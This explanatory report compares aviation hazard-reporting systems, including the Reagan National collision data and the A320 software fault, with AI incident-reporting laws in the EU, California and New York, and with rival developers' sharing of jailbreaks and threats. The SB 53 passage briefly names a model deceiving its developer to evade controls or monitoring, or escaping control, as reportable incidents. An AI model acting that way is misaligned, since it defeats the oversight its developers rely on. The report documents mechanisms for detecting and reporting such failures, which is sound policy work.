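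In the EU, a 2014 regulation requires staff and companies to report occurrences, and national authorities to send their records to a common database. A company that finds a possible safety risk in its own report must give its authority the preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days of reporting the occurrence, and should normally finish the analysis within three months. Authorities and accident investigators across the EU can search the full database, but manufacturers cannot freely search it for failures of their products, so they still depend on their customers' reports or have to request the relevant extract.

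In 2024 the FAA extended its requirement for safety management systems to manufacturers, as Congress had instructed after the 737 MAX crashes. A safety management system is a formal process for finding hazards, assessing their risk and checking whether remedies work. US airlines already had to have one. The rule covers companies that hold both the design and the production approval for the same product, and gives existing manufacturers until May 2027 to put their systems into operation. Manufacturers must let employees report hazards confidentially, and must send the FAA a summary of those reports twice a year.

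The rules for these systems also require a company to notify others when it identifies a hazard that they could help to address. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to tell airlines about damaged lugs on the MD-11, but only if it had first recognised the damage as a hazard. The rules could still have helped by making Boeing monitor whether later reports agreed with its 2007 judgement. They do not create a shared database, so the FAA's service difficulty reports, which name parts inconsistently, would still have had to be searched separately.

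### What the safety record can prove

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. This is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, since most of them do not have to use it. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because an airline with twice as many reports as another may have more hazards or pilots who are more willing to report them.

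A low number of hazard reports can be a worse sign than a high number. The Army brigade whose helicopter was involved in the Washington collision had received none from its pilots in the year before the accident.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the FAA and the industry, says that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits its own method, in which specialists study accidents and incidents, choose the most effective remedies and track whether airlines adopt them. Supporters of data sharing often point to the fall in deaths too, but ASIAS began only in 2007, so it can explain very little of the fall. ASRS had already been running for 22 years in 1998, so its existence alone does not explain why the risk fell so far over the next decade.

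The improvement in US airline safety was too large to be luck. In the 1970s the United States had an air disaster "every year or so", according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Between February 2009 and January 2025, US passenger airlines had no major crashes. If such crashes had still happened once a year on average, the chance of going almost 16 years without one would have been about one in nine million.

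The cause is much harder to work out, because several improvements came at the same time. The encyclopedia article *TWA Flight 514* explains that after the crash, controllers began telling pilots which altitude to maintain until they reached a published part of the approach, and the FAA required airlines to install ground proximity warning systems. Either change could prevent a similar accident even if no pilot read a NASA alert. Engines and pilot training also improved. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* credits the industry's safety to technology, operational practices, regulation and a professional workforce.

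The national accident rate doesn't show whether joining the channels has worked either. According to Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*, the US civil aviation accident rate fell from 6.6 per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 to 4.5 in 2024, a drop of about a third while ASIAS was growing. But most of these accidents involve private and other small aircraft, whose pilots contribute far less data than airlines do.

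Data sharing probably helped, because many remedies began with someone noticing a pattern in earlier incidents. Working out how much of the fall it caused would require comparing similar airlines that did and did not share data, which is hard now that nearly all large US airlines take part. Individual cases show more clearly how the channels work under pressure.

### From one incident to a worldwide order in 29 days

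On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet on its way from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The dates below come mainly from Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), a blog's copy of the NTSB's account.

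| Date in 2025 | Days since incident | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | 0 | The NTSB learns of the incident |
| 31 October | 1 | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 7 November | 8 | The NTSB links the descent to a probable switch between flight-control computers |
| 28 November | 29 | Airbus alerts operators; EASA and the FAA issue emergency directives |
| 30 November, 12:01 a.m. | 31 | The FAA's deadline for US airlines |

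The entry for 7 November comes from AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, and the deadline comes from Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). Finding the fault took nearly all the time. Once Airbus had identified a weakness in one software version of the elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll, the alert and both orders followed on a single day.

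Airlines had to replace the affected version, L104, with L103+. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that most aircraft needed a simple update from the cockpit, while about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware. Soon afterwards, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

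The companies and agencies with the relevant knowledge were already working together when Airbus found the weakness. The NTSB had brought in JetBlue, the pilots' union and the FAA. French investigators had also joined, with technical advisers from Airbus, EASA and Thales, the company that examined the computers. The aircraft's recorders and computers held evidence from the flight, so the group did not have to wait for a trend to appear in a database.

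Airbus also told airlines, in a statement quoted by Schuurman, that solar flares could expose the fault and, in the worst case, cause an elevator movement severe enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. One minor incident was enough to prompt action once Airbus had accepted that the next could be catastrophic. The FAA skipped the usual consultation and published the directive as a final rule in January 2026, while still inviting comments.

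This speed would be hard to repeat for every fault. A working replacement already existed, airlines could install it quickly on most aircraft, and injuries had guaranteed an investigation. If the same drop had occurred while everyone was wearing a seat belt, it might have led only to a maintenance entry. In January, the NTSB described the software as a possible contributing factor, so regulators had acted before investigators were certain of the cause.

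### Thousands of close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a published path beside the Potomac River. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet (23 metres) below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33.

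Unlike the A320 fault, this danger had appeared in records for years. The NTSB compared each reporting system's records on airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| Source | Period | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls among 16,116 reports | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls among 172,518 reports | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
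| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls | The public |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport | The Army |
| FAA risk-screening software, from radar data | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| FAA performance data, from radar | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet | FAA air traffic staff |

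Most of the 15,214 encounters, the best-known figure, were not near misses. The count included aircraft up to a nautical mile apart, which is almost two kilometres, and controllers may allow aircraft to pass closer than usual if a pilot can see the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it. The encounters accounted for 1.6% of the airport's 944,179 commercial flights in the period. But in 85 of them, about two a month, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

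The FAA could have used the closest encounters to roughly estimate the danger. If an analyst had assumed that one in 1,000 encounters within 500 feet would end in a collision, the chance of at least one collision in 348 encounters would have been 29%. The assumption would have been a guess, but anyone working through it would have had to ask whether the route was acceptable.

The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all these sources and still missed the risk. It had no agreed definition of "too close" and did not use the performance data to track such encounters before the crash. Its screening software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. If the helicopter pilot had agreed to keep clear, a close pass could comply with the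 rules and still be dangerous.

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that instructs pilots to climb or descend, but it withholds these instructions below 900 feet on descent to avoid false alarms. It therefore gave none in the low airspace near Reagan National where Route 4 passed beneath the approach to runway 33. Comparing airports by the rate of these instructions could have been reassuring, because the rate near Reagan National was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257. ASIAS had identified some risk farther from the airport but could not detect it close in.

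Everyone outside the FAA had even less information. PSA belonged to ASIAS, but it could not see the radar-based distances and had found no heightened risk of a collision with helicopters. The Army did not belong to ASIAS or request FAA data. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit. One operator changed its procedures when it learned that it had.

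Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chairman, told CBS News that the encounters "looked like noise in the data". That may explain why analysts missed them, but controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without a statistical search. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a working group at the control tower proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Members told investigators that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt the idea. The group also asked for "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

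In 2023 the FAA also turned down a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport, according to WTOP News' *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026). Jana Price led the NTSB's work on the safety data. Her presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), listed fear of retaliation for raising safety issues among the problems in the FAA's air traffic organisation.

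More complete data sharing might therefore have helped PSA and the Army, but it would not by itself have fixed the FAA's response. The NTSB's probable cause included the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations. The NTSB listed poor data sharing between organisations as a contributing factor.

The National Academies' *Aviation Safety in the National Capital Region*, published on 18 November 2026, supports the same reading. According to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, the committee found that the FAA had not consistently used the information it had to identify new hazards or check whether its remedies worked. It also found that the Army's risk assessment for the flight had not explicitly listed a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. Some of the weaknesses remained almost two years after the crash.

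The FAA has since acted on the same kinds of data. It removed the dangerous part of Route 4 and searched for similar conflicts elsewhere. At Van Nuys in California, the FAA lowered the traffic pattern by 200 feet and reported fewer collision warnings for aircraft landing at nearby Burbank. CBS News reported that close encounters with helicopters in Las Vegas fell by 30% within three weeks of changes there. Three weeks is too short to rule out chance or a seasonal drop in traffic, but both cases show that officials could have tested a change before anyone died.

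The NTSB wants the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of such events and promptly tell the operators involved. These are among 33 recommendations it made to the agency. Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* reported that the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's responses unacceptable by September 2026. A U.S. House bill has sections on close encounters and on notifying those involved. In October, Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had passed different aviation safety bills. Lawmakers were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November.

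## What must AI developers and deployers report to governments?

American airlines have had to report defects since 1964, but most legal duties to report AI faults are less than two years old or have not yet begun. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. California has required some developers to report incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. These laws differ on how much harm must occur before anyone has to report it, and on what the receiving office must do with the report.

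### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's strictest requirements concern high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as assessing people's credit and triaging emergency patients.

Most of the duties fall on a system's "provider". *Article 26*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the law, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A developer that sells a finished tool is a provider. So is a software company that builds a tool on a developer's model, although it is also one of that developer's deployers.

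Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised.

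The word "indirectly" matters for AI because it covers harm that occurs when someone relies on a system's mistake. For example, a patient can be harmed when a doctor relies on a tool that wrongly ranks the patient as low priority. The definition leaves out near misses, so if a nurse notices the mistake before the patient is harmed, the provider has nothing to report under Article 73.

The deadlines depend on the type of harm. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, gives the provider up to 15 days to report in most cases and 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is part of a widespread infringement (a breach of the law that affects people in several countries). The provider must report sooner if it has already established that its system probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete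 report first and the rest later.

These periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. In American aviation law, a manufacturer's deadline starts only once it has decided that a defect is reportable. The EU's rule for AI closes most of this loophole, but not all of it, because an event is a serious incident only if the AI system contributed to it. A hospital may know for weeks that a patient received treatment too late before anyone suspects the software.

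After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, a requirement the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls crucial. The rule is hard to apply to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can update the model while the software company that built a tool on it leaves the tool unchanged, and Article 73 restricts the provider of the high-risk system, which in this case is the software company.

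Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. According to Taylor Wessing, "immediately" means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance.

Even if no one has been harmed, a deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk when staff follow the instructions must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and must stop using the system. This is the closest the EU's scheme comes to a near-miss rule. One wrong ranking that a nurse catches might not trigger it, but a repeated error probably would. The duty to stop using the system could also discourage reporting, since a hospital that acknowledges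 a risk loses a system its staff depend on.

On paper, these rules connect the parties better than American aviation law, which requires airlines to report only to the FAA. A European hospital would have to tell both the provider and the authority, so the authority could compare two accounts of the same event.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the provider's report. It must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If the same tool causes serious incidents in Spain and Finland, the Commission should hear about both. This fits the first aim in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), to create an early-warning system that reveals harmful patterns.

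Article 73 does not require the Commission or the national authority to warn other hospitals that use the tool. Article 20 requires a provider that corrects or withdraws a non-compliant high-risk system to inform its deployers, but the duty depends on the provider first accepting that the system does not comply.

Article 73 makes large exceptions for industries that already have reporting rules. For a high-risk system that is a medical device or a safety component of one, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so companies report injuries to patients under medical device law instead. Taylor Wessing lists financial services and critical infrastructure among the other sectors with a similar exception. These exceptions spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but reports about one model may go to separate authorities for hospitals, banks and power grids.

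### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. It postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The main reasons legislators gave for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the law were late.

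Article 26 is among the postponed rules, so a European hospital does not yet have to report an AI incident under it. It is less clear whether providers must report under Article 73. The Omnibus did not postpone its chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not yet apply. The most natural reading is that providers have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027. A cautious company might still report a death, since the text does not expressly excuse it.

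Many older systems will remain outside the rules even after those dates. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. When a tool is built on a hosted model, its own code may stay the same for years while the model's developer replaces the model several times. The Omnibus does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change to the tool's design.

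Companies also had to prepare without settled guidance. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, almost eight weeks late, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. When the Commission asked for comments, it told companies that the rules would apply from August 2026. The draft therefore predates the Omnibus and cannot resolve the confusion over when Article 73 takes effect. It does settle some practical points. For example, if nobody knows exactly where an incident happened, the provider notifies the authority in the country where the deployer's business is located, according to the law firm Freshfields.

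The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Where the same company or group developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the provider reports to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, even if the incident happened in another country. If an American developer with a representative in Ireland sold a triage tool to a Spanish hospital, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority about an injury in Spain. Medical devices and several other kinds of system are exempt from this arrangement.

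### Developers of the most advanced models

One European reporting duty is already in force. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible remedies. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, without undue delay. Systemic risk, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is a risk that is specific to highly capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

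Exact deadlines for these reports come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the time allowed for the first report:

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
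| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. Under the Code, the developer must report the theft of weights even if nobody has yet used the stolen copy to cause harm. After the first report, it must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Article 73 does not require such regular updates from the provider of a high-risk system.

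Developers have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant developers had signed the Code and that the AI Office spent the first year in technical discussions with them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and order a model off the market. It still prefers discussion and intends to use these powers when that fails.

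A company that builds products on a developer's model can also prompt an inquiry by complaining to the European Commission if it believes the developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to report serious incidents. But a company that has only noticed strange answers from a model may have no grounds to allege that the developer broke the law.

### California, New York and the federal government

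In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academics to help the state decide how to govern advanced AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harmful events, because even perfectly designed safety rules could not prevent every serious harm. They argued that existing agencies might not need new AI-specific powers to deal with many of the risks these reports uncovered. They also warned that any threshold for deciding whom a rule covers would be imperfect, whether it was based on computing power or the number of users.

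Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, three months after the report appeared. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

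The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

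A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An ordinary error does not qualify, whatever damage it causes, because the incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

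California requires developers to report deception even when it has not injured anyone, a kind of near miss that is not on the Code of Practice's list. The Code requires developers to report a serious theft of model weights within five days, while California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer that follows both sets of rules will therefore give each government some early warnings that the other has no right to receive.

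SB 53 does not require deployers to report anything. The Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, and a deployer's employee could use it, but the office does not have to review those reports. The office may, but need not, send what it learns to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. The law does not list foreign governments or companies that use the model as recipients.

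New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It builds on California's framework but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has also taken up regulation of advanced AI in SB 315. A developer that operates nationwide may therefore have to report the same incident to several states under different deadlines.

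The United States had no general federal reporting law for AI developers as of early October 2026. Such a law could give all these reports a common recipient. SB 53 lets California's emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rule if it is at least as strict. A developer could then comply with the California rule by following the federal one.

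### The duties compared

The table covers the EU's rules and California's, and marks those that are not yet fully in effect.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Must the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (probably little effect before December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious harm to people, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No | Yes: a national authority tells the Commission, and the AI Office tells one national authority |
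| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident, or a risk in normal use | Immediately for an incident; without undue delay for a risk | Provider and national authority | Partly, through the duty to report risks | Yes, the authority tells the Commission about serious incidents |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (in force) | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Partly, through security breaches | Article 55 does not require it |
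| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Partly, through deception of the developer | No, but it may |

Leaving out most near misses lengthens the wait for reports of a fault, as the earlier waiting-time formula, k / (p × r), illustrates. Suppose a model's fault appears 20 times a year among all the organisations that use it, and one case in ten causes serious harm. An office that receives only the harmful cases will get two reports a year and wait two and a half years for its fifth. If it also received the near misses, it would have five reports in three months. Serious harm would occur about once every six months on average, so most of the injuries expected during the longer wait could still be avoided.

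There is a reasonable case for requiring reports only after harm occurs, because AI models make small mistakes constantly and an authority that received a report of each one would have no time to study any of them. Legislators could instead limit reports to cases that might have caused death or serious injury, as the EU does for aviation occurrences that may represent a significant risk. But someone would then have to judge what might have happened, and the MD-11 case shows how badly an experienced manufacturer can misjudge that.

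### The same fault in a hospital and a bank

Suppose an American developer updates a hosted model, and the new version sometimes ignores the last pages of long documents. A hospital in Spain uses a triage tool that a software company built on the model. The tool misses a patient's latest test results and ranks the case too low, and the delay causes a lasting injury. A bank in California uses the same model to summarise loan applications. The model misses customers' recent repayments, so the bank turns down people who could afford the loans.

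The hospital sees a triage error and the bank sees poor summaries. Neither knows about the other's problem, and they may not know that the developer has just changed the model. The table shows which AI laws would require a report in December 2026 and in March 2028. It assumes that the model is advanced enough for both Article 55 and SB 53 to apply, and that the triage tool is not a medical device. For March 2028, it also assumes that the tool first went on sale after 2 December 2027.

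| Who might report | December 2026 | March 2028, if the law stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Nothing due under the AI Act | Tells the software company and the Spanish authority |
| Software company | Probably nothing due under the AI Act | Reports to the Spanish authority within 15 days |
| Developer, about the patient | Reports to the AI Office within 15 days of becoming aware | The same |
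| Bank | Nothing due under SB 53 | The same |
| Developer, about the loans | Nothing due under SB 53 | The same |

In December 2026, only the model's developer is likely to send a report, and it can do so only if it knows about the injury. Neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires the hospital or the software company to tell the developer. The software company might do so because it wants the fault fixed or because its contract requires it. If it switches to another model instead, the AI Office may never hear of the case.

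By March 2028, a report of the injury would have a more reliable route to regulators. If the hospital identified the incident on 1 March, the draft guidance says it should tell the software company by 2 March. The company would then have until 17 March at the latest to report to the Spanish authority, or until 16 March if the period starts when the hospital becomes aware of the incident. A guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains the procedure to companies. The Spanish authority would have to notify the Commission immediately, and by then the AI Office might also hold the language model developer's own report under Article 55. Someone in the Commission would still need to recognise that the report about a triage tool and the report about a language model described the same fault.

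If the triage tool were a medical device, the injury would be reported to the medical device authority in both 2026 and 2028. If the software company had first sold the tool before December 2027 and not significantly changed its design, it would have no duty under Article 73 unless it had designed the tool for public authorities. In that case, it would have until August 2030 to comply.

Regulators would not see the Californian half of the fault in any version. Refusing a loan does not cause death or bodily injury, and the model has not deceived its developer or escaped its control. The patient's injury would not count in California either, because the developer never lost control of the model. American banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of certain serious computer-security incidents, but a working system that misreads some documents would probably not qualify. Customers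 could complain to the bank's regulators about unfair refusals, but they would not know that an AI model was the reason.

So no office would be sure of seeing both halves. The AI Office has the best chance, because a developer that traced the injury to its update might mention the Californian bank in its report. If the developer left the bank out, the AI Office would have no obvious way to learn about it. An identical bank in Spain might not fill the gap either, because the exception for financial services would limit its AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination against a group of customers.

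### Who can check whether the reports arrive?

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well these duties work. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, it need not publish even a total. Article 73 does not require the Commission or national authorities to publish the reports they receive, and the Commission's account of its first year of work with developers gives no count of incidents.

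Confidentiality encourages companies to describe their mistakes, and a public report on stolen weights could help another thief. But publishing the number of reports, the type of fault and the time each company took would reveal much less. The total would still need careful reading, because a count of zero in California's first summary could mean either that no incidents met the state's narrow definition or that developers did not report them.

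Few other countries have comparable systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The study also found a clear weakness in the exchange of risk information across borders. Its method could have missed confidential arrangements, and it is not presented as a ranking of the countries.

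The United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents in September 2026. It connects the two governments, so each can pass on only what it has learned. A Californian developer's report under SB 53 would reach Beijing only if the state's emergency office chose to send it to Washington and federal officials then chose to share it.

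## How do AI developers warn one another and the organisations that use their models?

A developer that finds a fault in its own model may suspect that a rival's model has the same fault. The reporting laws in the EU and California do not require the developer to warn the rival, and they impose few duties to warn deployers. Most warnings to rivals and deployers depend on voluntary agreements, contracts and what the developer chooses to publish.

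### Six rivals and a confidential agreement

The main sideways channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. In March 2025 all the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

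- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules;
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

The Forum had also arranged for researchers at rival companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users, whereas United Airlines had no such arrangement with TWA in 1974.

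The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a company may use what it learns from another. They include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents, but not warning customers. If Anthropic told Microsoft about a jailbreak, Microsoft could strengthen its own models, but the published list gives it no clear permission to alert a hospital that runs a chatbot on one of them. The full agreement is not public and may permit more. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not find out whether or how anyone enforces the agreement.

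Outsiders also know little about how much the companies share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members exchanged information about security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them make their models safer. It does not give the number of warnings or an example of one company fixing a fault because another had reported it.

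According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies use the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. Copying has safety consequences, but US officials estimate that it also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The case shows that rivals will cooperate against a common competitor, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would tell its rivals about an embarrassing fault of its own.

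The agreement probably does not cover everyday faults, such as the imaginary model skipping the last pages of long documents. It mentions flaws that affect a model's "intended functionality", but the Forum calls the agreement narrowly scoped, and its examples are of attacks and dangerous abilities. Developers outside the Forum receive nothing under the agreement, although in February the Forum planned to try sharing with some of them.

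### A proposed government centre

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, hospitals, water companies and other industries already have such centres, where members exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first centre for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies could use it to exchange information and brief the government, and federal agencies could then alert businesses to dangers, including vulnerabilities in AI models. Warnings shared between developers could therefore reach deployers, which the Forum's agreement does not provide for.

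The centre had no launch date in February 2026. Nick Andersen, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He did not want the government to duplicate what private companies were already doing. The technology industry's own centre had made a related case in IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. (A private organisation at Kennedy Space Center in Florida launched a body called AI-ISAC in October 2025, but it is not the one in the government's plan.)

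The government has since set up other bodies that partly overlap with the proposal. Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026, collects software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it checks reports, removes duplicates and passes the results to software makers and users. Gold Eagle could help fix a security hole that a model found in a hospital's database, but it would be the wrong place to report that the model itself had misread patients' records.

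In October President Donald Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the plans did not mention CISA. On 12 November the task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It is unclear whether the government still intends to open a separate AI-ISAC. For now, CISA's partners can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency under a playbook it published in January 2025 (CISA, 2025).

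### What a deployer receives

Deployers learn about faults mainly from documents that developers publish for all their customers.

| Document | When it appears | What a deployer can learn | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | When a model launches | Test results, known weaknesses and safeguards | How the model will behave in the deployer's own product |
| Change notice | Before the developer withdraws a version or alters a feature | The deadline for switching | How the replacement's answers will differ |
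| Status page | During a disruption | Whether the service is slow, failing or back to normal | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Post-incident report | After an investigation | The cause, the dates and the remedy | Which of the deployer's own results were wrong |

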